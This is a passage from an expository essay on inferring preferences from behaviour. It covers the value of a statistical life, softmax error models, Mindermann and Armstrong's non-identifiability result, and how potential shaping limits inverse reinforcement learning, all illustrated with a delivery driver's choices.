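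Estimates depend heavily on whose choices economists study. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* drew on 277 studies from 49 countries and found averages of $7.1 million to $8.5 million for OECD and high-income countries, but about $1 million for low- and middle-income ones. Income may be the most important reason for the difference. Poorer people have less money, so each dollar is worth more to them, and k/d only measures how bad death is compared with losing a dollar. We therefore can't conclude from the lower average that they mind dying less. We would have the same trouble comparing the driver's losses with another driver's if we measured hers in her own minutes and his in his.

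The wage figures also have problems. Neri points out that lawyers and investment bankers have safer jobs than miners and truck drivers and also earn more, so a simple comparison would suggest that workers accept lower pay for more dangerous work. Economists tried to correct for this by following the same workers from job to job, which removes differences in skill that stay the same over a career. According to Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, this reduced one kind of bias but showed how important others were. For instance, people who move to a better employer may get both higher pay and safer work. Lavetti and Schmutte (2018), in *Estimating Compensating Wage Differentials with Endogenous Job Mobility*, used records of every job in Brazil from 2003 to 2010 and found that common ways of following workers led economists to underestimate the extra pay for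 risk even more. They argue that economists can correct this by accounting for differences between employers.

A job also bundles several outcomes together, like the precaution that protects both the parcel and the pedestrian. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe taking a job as a tied sale, in which a worker sells her labour and buys all the job's attributes at once. Someone who gives up pay to leave a mine may be avoiding death, injury, dust or the dark. Unless economists can find jobs that combine these drawbacks in different proportions, they may attribute all the pay given up to the risk of death.

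Estimates from the same kind of data can differ depending on how they are calculated. *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (Solum, 2026) reports that the economist W. Kip Viscusi used job choices to estimate the value of an extra year of life in two ways. Estimating it directly gave higher values than deriving it from the value of a statistical life.

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, partly because it considered the estimates too uncertain. Hubbell and Krupnick object that the agency still counts the costs to industry, which are also uncertain, and that leaving out deaths biases decisions towards weak rules. In May the agency's head told Congress that it was working on a more precise method, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit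 Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026). But the OECD points out that policy decisions put an implicit value on the risk of death even when nobody states one. A regulator still has to adopt or reject a rule that saves lives at some cost, and either decision sets a bound on how much it values those lives.

### Beliefs that look like values

The driver's choices depend on what she thinks the risks are, but so far the observer has assumed that she knows the true risks. If she thinks a precaution lowers the chance of a loss L by d′, she accepts it when d′ × L is at least k, whatever the true reduction is. An observer who sees only her choices can learn about the product of d′ and L but can't separate the two, because doubling one and halving the other leaves the product unchanged.

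A nervous driver might think hurting a pedestrian is only as bad as 1,000 minutes of delay, a tenth of the original driver's figure, but overestimate every risk to pedestrians tenfold. When a precaution cuts the risk by 0.001, she thinks it cuts it by 0.01, so it is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 minutes to her. It is also worth 10 minutes to the original driver, because 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. Both would accept a 5-minute delay to take the precaution and refuse a 20-minute one, and they would make the same choices as each other about every other precaution against hitting pedestrians.

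A mistaken belief can even reverse the ranking an observer infers. Suppose the original driver is on an unfamiliar road and doesn't know there is a school around the corner. Slowing down would take two seconds and cut the chance of hurting someone by 0.001, but she thinks it would cut it by only 2 in a million. To her, that reduction is worth 0.000002 × 10,000 = 0.02 minutes, or just over one second, so she doesn't slow down. An observer who knows about the school and thinks she does too would conclude that hurting someone is no worse to her than 33 minutes of delay. If he already knows that she considers a broken parcel at least as bad as 40 minutes of delay, he would conclude that she cares more about parcels than about people, even though she would have slowed down if she had known about the school.

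The doctor's threshold has the same weakness. If she starts treating patients when their true risk is 10% because she thinks it is 20%, the observer will conclude that she considers missing a heart attack nine times as bad as treating needlessly, when she considers it only four times as bad. The OECD makes a similar criticism of wage studies, which have trouble separating the actual risks of a job from the risks that workers perceive. If miners underestimate the danger, they will accept too little extra pay, and economists will underestimate how much the miners value their lives. The OECD also notes that these studies rely on men in their prime who face accidents at work, whereas pollution mostly affects the very young and the old.

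One way to separate beliefs from values is to start with gambles whose odds the agent knows. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) works out the agent's utilities from her choices among such gambles, then compares these gambles with options whose odds she must judge for herself. For example, we could offer the driver a choice between a bet that pays £10 if a pedestrian steps into the road this morning and a ticket with a known chance of winning £10. If she switches from the bet to the ticket once the ticket's chance exceeds 1 in 500, she puts the chance of a pedestrian stepping out at about 1 in 500. This works only if £10 is worth as much to her on a morning when someone steps out as on any other.

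In practice, adding a few such gambles may not help much. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) simulated agents that chose somewhat noisily among uncertain options, then tried to recover their beliefs and utilities from realistic amounts of data. The two were hard to separate using the choices alone. Including gambles with known odds made it possible in principle to identify the utilities, but for the same total number of choices, it narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1%. Lotteries designed to measure utilities might do better, but Helzner leaves that question for later work.

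## Do an agent's mistakes reveal how it ranks the outcomes it avoids?

So far the driver has always done what she meant to do. Real drivers sometimes drop parcels, and occasionally hit people, by accident. If an agent makes a mistake less often when it minds the result more, an observer could rank the outcomes it avoids by counting how often each one happens anyway.

### Counting errors

The usual model of such mistakes is softmax choice, in which better options are exponentially more likely. If U(x) is the utility of option x and σ is the amount of noise in the agent's choices, the probability of choosing x is

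P(x) = exp(U(x)/σ) / [the sum of exp(U(y)/σ) over every option y on the menu].

With a very large σ the agent picks almost at random, and with σ close to zero it almost always picks the best option. The denominator is the same for every option, so it cancels when we divide one probability by another. Taking the logarithm leaves

ln(P(B)/P(C)) = (U(B) − U(C))/σ.

So if the driver smashes parcels (B) more often than she hurts pedestrians (C), she considers C worse. Her error rates also show how much worse she considers it. The logarithm of P(A)/P(C) is the drop in value from a safe delivery (A) to C, measured in units of noise, and the logarithm of P(A)/P(B) is the drop from A to B. Dividing the first by the second cancels σ and gives how many times as bad C is as B, so we don't need to offer her any gambles.

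Suppose a new driver values smashing a parcel (B) 5 units of noise below A and hurting someone (C) 10 units below A. She smashes a parcel about once in 150 trips and hurts someone about once in 22,000. An observer who knew both rates could take the natural logarithms of 150 and 22,000, which are about 5 and 10, and infer that C is twice as bad to her as B.

The observer could learn the order much sooner than the ratio. If B and C were equally bad, each mistake would be as likely to be one as the other, and the chance that five in a row were all smashed parcels would be 1 in 32. This driver makes five mistakes in about 750 trips, and usually all five are smashed parcels. Measuring the ratio requires waiting for injuries, because until one happens the observer has only a lower bound on how bad C is.

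Rawat and Rust describe three explanations of why choices might follow the softmax formula. Economists usually assume that the agent makes no mistakes. Its reward for each option includes a passing whim that the observer can't see, and if the whims follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, its choices fit the formula. On this account, a driver smashes a parcel because she wants to at that moment. Matejka and McKay (2015) derived the formula from the effort of learning about the options before a single choice, so that errors come from information the agent didn't think worth getting. Many computer scientists add a bonus for behaving randomly to the agent's reward, though Rawat and Rust don't see why people would care about that. An observer who treats smashed parcels as mistakes is therefore choosing between explanations that fit the same record.

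In a sequence of choices, the formula compares the total reward that follows each action. Dividing that total into rewards for single steps is a separate problem.

### The price of reliability

Suppose the new driver learns to concentrate better, which halves her noise but leaves her values as they were.

| | Smashes a parcel | Hurts a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Original noise | once in 150 trips | once in 22,000 trips |
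| Half the noise | once in 22,000 trips | once in 485 million trips |

An outcome that is L below A happens about once in exp(L/σ) trips, so halving the noise σ squares the average number of trips it takes to see one. If she makes 25,000 trips a year, an observer who saw an injury about once a year before the noise was halved would now wait about 19,000 years for one.

As the noise shrinks to zero, the probability that the agent chooses the best option rises to one and its error rates fall to zero. With any noise at all, unlimited data would determine how many times as bad C is as B, but with no noise even unlimited data would not. In practice data are limited, so mistakes become too rare to estimate this ratio long before the noise reaches zero.

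Mistakes that lead to a very bad outcome are rare, so they are as hard to observe as the mistakes of a very reliable driver. For the original driver, hurting a pedestrian (C) is a hundred times as bad as smashing a parcel (B). If she were noisy enough to smash a parcel once in 150 trips, B would be about 5 units of noise below A and C about 500, and the model predicts that she would hurt someone once in about 10²¹⁷ trips. No real driver is that safe, because roads get wet and children run out. Suppose she hurts someone once in a million trips instead. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so an observer who fits the softmax model to her record will place C only 13.8 units below A and conclude that hurting a pedestrian is less than three times as bad to her as smashing a parcel. He gets the order right, but he underestimates the ratio by a factor of more than 30.

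### Mistakes with a pattern

People make fairly predictable mistakes as well as random ones. They misjudge risks, fear losses too much and put off unpleasant tasks. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how such biases affect what an observer can learn. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check an estimate against it.

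They started from the Bellman equation, which defines how much each state is worth to a perfectly rational agent:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + βV(s′)].

This is Wentworth and Lorell's rule for working backwards, with a reward r added for each step. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Each bias changes one part of the equation.

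| Part of the equation | Bias that changes it |
|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | random mistakes, as in the softmax model |
| The probabilities P | optimism, pessimism, or misjudging how much control one has |
| The reward r | minding losses more than one enjoys gains |
| The sum of present and future reward | caring only about the most intense moment |
| The discount factor β | short-sightedness |

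The main test used 20 small, randomly generated worlds with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. A simulated person took up to 30 steps, and an observer who knew the person's exact bias and its strength calculated the probability of each reward function. With 30 steps, every bias except the one about losses had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than from a perfectly rational person. Optimism helped most. At many other strengths, especially extreme ones, the bias made the observer's task harder.

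A bias helps the observer when it makes behaviour depend on something a rational agent can ignore. In another test, simulated people crossed ice with holes in it to reach one of two prizes. From some squares, a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the prizes are worth. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, so the observer learns which prize is larger.

Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, she merged between the same two cars whatever her reward function was, and the observer gained 0.006 of the 2 bits needed to identify it. When she planned three steps ahead, the observer gained 1 bit, because she drove off the road to overtake the car in front if she cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise.

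They proved that in some problems rational behaviour carries no information about the reward, while softmax behaviour determines it completely. This can happen even in a single choice between two options. A rational agent takes the better option however small the difference in reward, whereas a softmax agent's probability of taking it depends on the size of that difference. But the proof assumes the observer knows that probability exactly, and estimating it for a reliable driver could take billions of trips.

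Short-sightedness could also reveal how our delivery driver ranks B and C. A short-sighted driver doesn't slow down in time, so she more often has to choose between hitting a child and hitting a wall. If she picks the wall, the observer learns that she would rather break the parcel than hit the child.

This works only if he knows that she is short-sighted. If he thinks she plans far ahead and makes a few random slips, he will assume she saw the choice coming, and may conclude that she hardly minds breaking parcels. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who applied the softmax model to people with other biases could end up further from the truth than if he had never watched them. A roughly correct model was much better. In many cases, knowing the kind of bias was enough, even without knowing its strength, and mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another was still better than assuming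 random slips.

### What else error rates measure

Ranking outcomes by their error rates relies on the noise being the same for all of them. If the driver's noise is twice as large when she handles parcels as when she drives near pedestrians, error rates of 1 in 150 for parcels and 1 in 22,000 for pedestrians mean that she considers the two outcomes equally bad. If it is three times as large, she considers a broken parcel worse. An observer can't determine from the error rates alone how the noise differs between the two.

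The noise might differ for many ordinary reasons. She handles slippery parcels on every trip but may rarely pass close to a pedestrian. She may have been braking for people for twenty years and carrying parcels for a month. She may also watch pedestrians more closely because she would hate to hurt one, in which case her low error rate with them does reflect her values. But it might equally reflect an alarm her employer fitted to the van, which beeps when someone steps into the road.

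Jacob et al. (2024), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, provide some evidence that mistakes depend on skill and difficulty. They assumed that each agent can do only a limited amount of computation, rather than adding the same noise to every decision, and estimated that limit together with the agent's goals. In tests on routes, conversations and human chess games, their model predicted behaviour at least as well as softmax, and the estimated limits correlated with players' skill and task difficulty. A chess player who loses her queen in a complicated position doesn't value it less than she would in a simple one.

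Even if the noise is the same for every outcome, an observer needs to know its exact distribution to measure how much worse C is than B. If the noise were normally distributed, the same two error rates would imply that C is about 1.6 times as bad as B instead of twice as bad. *Time will tell* (2018) argues that, in general, noisy choices reveal preferences only under assumptions about how the noise is distributed, and shows that data on how long people take to choose can replace some of those assumptions.

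Psychologists often model decision times with drift-diffusion, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a barrier for one of the two options. The evidence drifts towards the better option on average, but with random variation. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a version in which the drift rate is the difference between the two utilities, and the choices follow the softmax formula if we ignore the times. The model predicts faster decisions when the preference is stronger, which is why *ResponseRank* (2025) treats a faster decision as a sign of a stronger preference.

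In principle, response times could solve the problem of the reliable driver. As the gap between two options grows, errors become exponentially rarer, but the time taken to choose falls only roughly in inverse proportion to the gap. If C is twice as far below A as B is, the model predicts that she takes about twice as long to choose A over B as to choose A over C, even if she never gets either wrong. In practice, her times also depend on how cautious she is and how quickly she can see and move, and if she brakes by reflex, she isn't weighing the options at all.

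An observer could also collect more mistakes by watching a whole fleet, but most of those mistakes would come from the worst drivers. If one driver in a hundred hurts someone once every 1,000 trips and the rest almost never do, the fleet's rate is about 1 in 100,000 trips, which matches no individual driver's rate. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) addresses a similar problem that arises when researchers pool the choices of people with different preferences, and uses response times to estimate the average strength of preference.

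### Planners and rewards

Each of these methods assumes something about how an agent gets from what it wants to what it does. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) concluded that without any such assumption, an observer could learn nothing about an agent's reward function, even if he knew its whole policy.

They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her planner, a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits her behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the policy she follows.

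Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because we can combine any R with a planner that returns π for every reward function. So the driver's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

This matters for a machine meant to act on her behalf. Its regret is how much worse it does, by her true reward function, than the best possible policy. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function it can't rule out for which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

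Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They then construct four rivals to the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour, which for the driver would be these:

| Planner | Reward function | What this would say about the driver |
|---|---|---|
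| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She drives by rote and wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to make exactly these movements, for their own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | She hates these movements and always does what she hates most |
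| The reverse of her true planner | The reverse of her true reward | She wants to smash parcels and hurt people, and fails on nearly every trip |

We can write a program for any of the first three pairs by adding a few lines to a program for the policy. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. These three are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit.

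The fourth pair is about as simple as the true one. The reversed planner, −p, treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. If we give it −R, the two minus signs cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. A preference for short programs therefore can't reliably distinguish a driver who tries to protect people from one who tries to hurt them and keeps failing.

We can use the same trick on B and C alone. Suppose the driver has the swapped utilities, so that she would rather hit a child than break a parcel, and a planner that always confuses those two outcomes. If she had to choose between hitting the child and hitting the wall, she would hit the wall by mistake. These utilities and this planner together fit everything the original driver would do, including her choice from the menu {B, C}. That choice shows which outcome she considers worse only if we assume that she didn't make it by mistake.

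Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that a realistic pair would be more complicated than the first three in the table, because it would have to specify how large each bias is in every situation. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is irrational, and a person may change her mind when someone argues with her.

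Poker provides a more realistic case than drivers who want to run people over and always fail. Alice has four tens, and only one possible hand would beat hers. Bob has raised confidently. She can call and compare hands, or fold and let him win. She may want the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to lose to him so that he is in a good mood later.

| | Thinks Bob's hand is worse | Thinks Bob's hand is better |
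|---|---|---|
| Wants to win money | calls | folds |
| Wants Bob to win | folds | calls |

If she calls, an observer learns that one of two combinations is true, but nothing about her goal by itself. Watching her earlier games may not help, because she could have played hard all evening to make Bob's final victory sweeter. Asking her may not help either, since people have good reasons to lie about both poker and attraction. If she had more options, such as raising, her choice might rule out more combinations, but the observer would also have to consider more theories about how she expects him to respond.

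### Deciding what counts as a mistake

One objection to Mindermann and Armstrong is that their argument would undermine science in general. The laws of physics and the initial state of the universe explain what happens. A single "law" that lists every event would too, but physicists don't worry about that. Their conjecture could also be false. If people's brains contain something like goals and a planner, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might include both.

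These replies are reasonable for the first three pairs but weaker against the reversed one. A program that assigns 0, 100 and 10,000 to the driver's outcomes and picks the lowest number is about as short as one that assigns 0, −100 and −10,000 and picks the highest. The first could describe a driver who minimises harm or one who loves harm and always fails to cause it. Either description is enough to predict what she does, but a machine that is going to pursue her goals more competently than she does has to choose between them.

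Mindermann and Armstrong propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Since observation alone can't justify these judgements, people must already share some assumptions. One might be that a driver who hits someone, screams and calls an ambulance didn't mean to do it.

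The softmax model already contains such an assumption, that σ is positive. If we flip the signs of σ and all the driver's utilities, the formula gives the same probabilities, but now she is most likely to do what she likes least. Laidlaw and Russell likewise had to limit the kinds of mistake their doctor could make.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) shows how an observer can infer preferences using a richer set of assumptions. It addresses cases such as a woman who smokes every day but wishes she could quit. An observer using a softmax model would predict her behaviour well and conclude that she values smoking. The paper's model allows for random slips, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a bias in which rewards become much more tempting when they are close. Someone with this bias might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow,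 but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

In Evans and colleagues' main example, an agent walks to lunch three times. It eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, after taking a long route that avoids the doughnut shop. If we ignore temptation, the agent seems to prefer doughnuts. Their model gave a 59% probability that it prefers the café, because the detour suggests that it was trying to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points.

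That is close to an even split, and it measures whether the model's inferences match people's, not whether either are right about what the agent wants. In another experiment, people explained the same walk in different ways. Some thought the agent was resisting temptation, while others thought it had been heading for a noodle shop that it didn't know was closed. The model can assign a probability to each of several such explanations, which is safer than settling on one, but it includes only the biases that its designers built in.

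Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to have a machine learn people's biases from their behaviour on many similar tasks. They concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases, according to Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). Chan and colleagues add that the method did only slightly better than assuming softmax, which Shah's team attributed to their neural network being less reliable than exact planning.

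Researchers can also test a model of mistakes on tasks where they think they know what people want, such as a game with a score. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) describes a model that accounts for consistent habits as well as random slips. This model predicted people's behaviour better than softmax did. If softmax can't explain what people do when their reward is known, it can't be trusted to infer their reward when it is unknown. The test also makes a normative assumption, that the players want to score points.

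No model of people will be perfect, so it matters how much harm a small error does. When actions can vary continuously, Hong and colleagues proved that for any model and any set of observations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. They consider such a person unlikely, because her behaviour has to depart from the model at precisely the actions the observer happened to see.

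They proved a more encouraging result under a further condition, which is roughly that making an outcome more attractive never makes the agent turn away from it. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most 2/c times the error in the model of the agent, where c measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the inferred reward moves away from the right one. They also tested this on a video game in which ten people tried to land a spacecraft. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash, but as the researchers made their model of the players more accurate, their estimate of where the players were trying to land improved steadily.

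The players were aiming for the landing site, so their steering depended on it all the time. An avoided outcome affects behaviour much less, which makes c very small. For the new driver, with utilities measured in units of noise, c is at most the probability that she hurts someone, about 1 in 22,000. The guarantee therefore multiplies any error in the model by at least 44,000, and by nearly a billion if she halves her noise.

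## What stays hidden when decisions follow one another?

Suppose the observer knows the driver's whole policy and exactly how what she wants determines what she does. He still has to work out the reward for each step of a delivery, but her choice at each step depends on all the reward she expects from there on. If she never turns into the back lane, she may dislike the lane itself or something it leads to, and her behaviour may be the same in either case.

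### The inequalities of Ng and Russell

When Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, they started with an agent that makes no mistakes. Such an agent follows a policy π only if it couldn't do better by taking a different action somewhere. So in every state s, and for every other action a,

r(s, π(s)) + β E[V(s′) | s, π(s)] ≥ r(s, a) + β E[V(s′) | s, a].

E is the expected value, s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is the total discounted reward from following π from s′ onwards. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assumed that rewards depend only on the state. The reward of the present state is then the same on both sides and cancels, leaving the condition that π's action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

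V is itself a sum of rewards, weighted by how often and how soon the policy reaches each state. If the matrix P_π holds the transition probabilities under the policy, and P_a those under action a, then V = (I − βP_π)⁻¹ r, where I is the identity matrix. The conditions become

(P_π − P_a)(I − βP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a.

With 1,000 states and three actions, this gives 2,000 inequalities. The feasible set contains every reward function that satisfies all of them.

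A reward of zero everywhere always fits the observed choices, because both sides of the comparison are then zero. It is consistent with every delivery the driver makes, but a machine that learned it would have no reason to deliver anything. If a reward function fits, so does any positive multiple of it, and so does the sum of any two functions that fit.

Now suppose the driver's policy never leads to hurting a pedestrian (C), whatever state she starts from. The reward for C then has no effect on the value of any other state. It appears only on the right-hand side of the inequalities, as part of what she would get by doing something else. Lowering it makes those inequalities easier to satisfy, so again it has no lower limit. It does have an upper limit, because if the reward were high enough, she would do better by driving at people.

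On the icy shortcut, she can only hit a wall (B) or a pedestrian (C). Her policy there is to hit the wall, so B must be at least as good as C. But the values of B and C could still be lowered together without limit without contradicting her policy, and if the shortcut didn't exist, each could be lowered independently.

Ng and Russell therefore needed a rule for picking one reward function from the feasible set, and they chose the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. They also limited the size of the rewards, since doubling every reward would double the margin. For a driver choosing between A, B and C, the widest margin comes from giving A the highest reward allowed and both B and C the lowest, so the method rates B and C as equally bad regardless of how she ranks them. Rawat and Rust add that, according to a 2007 paper by Ramachandran and Amir,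 the method implicitly assumes that most rewards are zero.

### What a noisy agent adds

A softmax agent takes every action some of the time, which gives the observer equations instead of inequalities. For any two actions a and a′ in the same state,

σ ln(π(a | s)/π(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

Here Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[V(s′) | s, a] is the value of taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. The value of a state is V(s) = σ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), which is close to the value of the best action when there is little noise.

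These equations compare actions within a state, but they don't compare one state with another, so one number per state is left over.

Cao and colleagues proved that the observer can take this number to be the value of the state, and that he can choose it freely. For any choice of v(s) in each state, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and gives every state the chosen value:

r(s, a) = σ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − β E[v(s′) | s, a].

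An observer with unlimited data on an agent's choices could assume that being in a ditch is wonderful or terrible for the agent, and in either case find rewards that fit those choices perfectly.

Any two reward functions that fit are related by potential shaping. To shape a reward function, we choose a number h(s) for each state, called its potential, and define

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[h(s′) | s, a] − h(s).

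At each step, the agent gains the discounted expected potential of the next state and loses the potential of the present one. It loses what it gained on entering a state when it leaves that state, so over a whole history everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof that shaping doesn't affect a softmax agent's behaviour. In our notation, shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, h(s), and softmax choices depend only on the differences between those values.

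Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving the converse, that only shaping leaves the policy unchanged. If two reward functions produce the same policy, their Q-values in each state must differ by the same amount, h(s), for every action. The state values then also differ by h(s). An action's reward is its Q-value minus the discounted expected value of the next state, so the two reward functions must differ exactly as the shaping formula describes.

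The simplest reward function that fits has v(s) = 0 everywhere, so that r(s, a) = σ ln π(a | s). It rewards each action according to how often the agent takes it. For example, take the new driver, who values smashing a parcel 5 units of noise below a delivery and hurting someone 10 units below. At the depot, she can take the main road, where she is certain to deliver the parcel, or the icy shortcut. Without discounting, the rewards in units of noise are as follows:

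| Step | Her true reward | Reward based on how often she does it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the main road and delivers | 0 | −0.01 |
| Turns onto the ice | 0 | −5.00 |
| Hits the wall, once on the ice | −5 | −0.01 |
| Hits a pedestrian, once on the ice | −10 | −5.01 |

In the last column, each of the three possible trips totals 0.01 less than under her true rewards, so both columns predict the same behaviour. But in the last column, smashing the parcel is no worse than delivering it, and she seems to hate turning onto the ice. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods tacitly assume that the agent cares only about its immediate reward, which leads to this kind of misattribution.

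The last two rows still differ by 5 in both columns because the wall and the pedestrian are options in the same state. Shaping can change how two outcomes compare only when different steps lead to them.

### A scraped van and a broken parcel

Suppose a trainee driver comes to a junction with three routes to the customer. The main road is uneventful, a narrow gate always scrapes the van (X), and a rough track always breaks the parcel (Y). In units of noise, her true rewards are 0 for an uneventful trip, −1 for X and −3 for Y. She cares only about what happens on each route, and there is no discounting. We then give X a potential of 4 and every other state a potential of 0.

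| Route | True reward for the turn, then the outcome | Total | Shaped reward for the turn, then the outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0, then 0 | 0 | 0, then 0 | 0 |
| Gate (X) | 0, then −1 | −1 | 4, then −5 | −1 |
| Track (Y) | 0, then −3 | −3 | 0, then −3 | −3 |

Under the shaped rewards, a scraped van (−5) looks worse than a broken parcel (−3), although the trainee minds the scrape much less. The shaped rewards describe someone who loves driving through narrow gates and hates scratches. Under both sets of rewards, she would take the main road on 70.5% of trips, the gate on 26% and the track on 3.5%, so no amount of watching her at this junction can show which set is hers.

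The difference matters when the same action starts to have a different result. Suppose builders widen the gate but leave a steep kerb behind it, so that driving through no longer scrapes the van but always breaks the parcel. By the trainee's true rewards, going through the gate is now worth −3. The shaped rewards still give 4 for turning towards the gate, then −3 for the broken parcel, a total of +1. A machine that maximised the shaped rewards would break the parcel on every trip. If we used them to predict the trainee's behaviour, we would expect her to take the gate on 72% of trips, but she would take it on about 4.5%.

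Economists have worried about this kind of failure since at least 1976, when Robert Lucas warned that people's decision rules change when governments change their policies. Cao and colleagues conclude from this that a reward function that fits the observed behaviour is not enough to predict behaviour in a changed environment, and that one may need the agent's actual rewards.

The shaped rewards fail here because the observer attached the 4 to turning towards the gate. If the observer had attached it to ending up with a scraped van, a trip that ended with a broken parcel wouldn't have earned it, and the total would correctly have been −3. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that shaping of this kind, which depends on where the agent ends up, leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. But while the gate always scraped the van, turning towards it and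 getting a scraped van always went together, so the observer had no reason, from the trainee's behaviour, to attach the 4 to one instead of the other.

### Assumptions that fix the reward

Economists often deal with the free number in each state by assuming that they already know the reward for one action there, called the anchor action. Kang explains how this determines all the other rewards:

1. The choice probabilities show how much better or worse each action is than the anchor action.
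2. For the anchor action a*, softmax choice implies that V(s) = r(s, a*) + β E[V(s′) | s, a*] − σ ln π(a* | s). The observer knows everything in this equation except V, so he can solve for the value of every state.
3. He then has Q for every action, and subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state leaves the reward.

The assumption is reasonable if one action has a known reward. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read fiction in instalments. Readers could stop after any episode, and the researchers assumed that stopping had a reward of zero and that nothing followed it.

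The trainee's accidents don't offer an option like that. Once she has scraped the van, her only "action" in X is to suffer the scrape. An observer who sets the reward for that action to zero, and does the same in Y, will conclude that scraped vans and broken parcels don't bother her. His model will instead give −1 for turning towards the gate and −3 for turning onto the track. It fits her behaviour perfectly, but after the builders have been, it gives −1 for the gate instead of −3. To avoid this mistake, he would need to know how bad X and Y are, which is what he was trying to find out.

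Kang calls the anchor action "a normalization, not a restriction", because the model can represent any softmax behaviour whatever reward we give the anchor. For the same reason, we can't tell from behaviour observed in one environment that the anchor's reward is wrong, which is why Rawat and Rust call the assumption about that reward "far from innocuous".

The observer could instead assume, as Ng and Russell did, that rewards depend only on the state. The three turns at the junction must then have the same reward, which rules out the shaped rewards in the table. The observer can correctly infer that X is 1 unit worse than an uneventful trip and Y is 3 units worse.

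Fu and colleagues (2018) used this idea in a method that learns a reward and a potential separately. Rawat and Rust report that Fu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged "ant" by disabling two of its legs. An ant trained with an earlier method, which mixes up the reward with the way the environment works, failed completely. The reward learned by the new method let the ant develop a crawl.

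According to Kang, the new method is guaranteed to find the right reward only if rewards depend on the state alone, every action's result is certain, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches its ideal end point. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity can return. Rawat and Rust note that economists can rarely assume the first condition, because people usually care about what they do as well as where they end up. If the trainee avoided the gate partly because squeezing through it made her nervous, an observer who ignored her nervousness would overestimate how much she minds a scraped van.

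### Events that never happen

Besides potential shaping, changes to the rewards for events of probability zero are also a source of ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied softmax agents in tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They proved that two reward functions give every possible history the same probability if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, by these changes, or by both.

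A softmax agent with finitely many actions takes each one with positive probability, so the only events with probability zero are those it can't bring about. A driver in a town with no river can't sink her van, so her behaviour won't show how much she would mind. If she can turn the wheel to any angle, the probability that she turns it to exactly 12.5 degrees is also zero. A reward function with an enormous penalty at exactly that angle would still fit her behaviour, but the penalty would make no practical difference.

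The theorem doesn't cover perfect agents, but similar reasoning shows why they are harder to learn from. A perfect agent gives zero probability to everything it avoids. Changing the reward for an avoided outcome doesn't affect the agent's total reward, so the same policy remains best unless the change makes that outcome attractive enough to pursue. Shaping adds more reward functions that fit the same policy. If the observer knows only that the driver's policy is best from the depot, he also can't use the icy shortcut to narrow down the reward function.

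Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also showed that when a softmax agent's reward depends on a limited number of features, the squared error in an observer's estimate of it falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of histories. However, their measure of error gives little weight to features that hardly affect behaviour.

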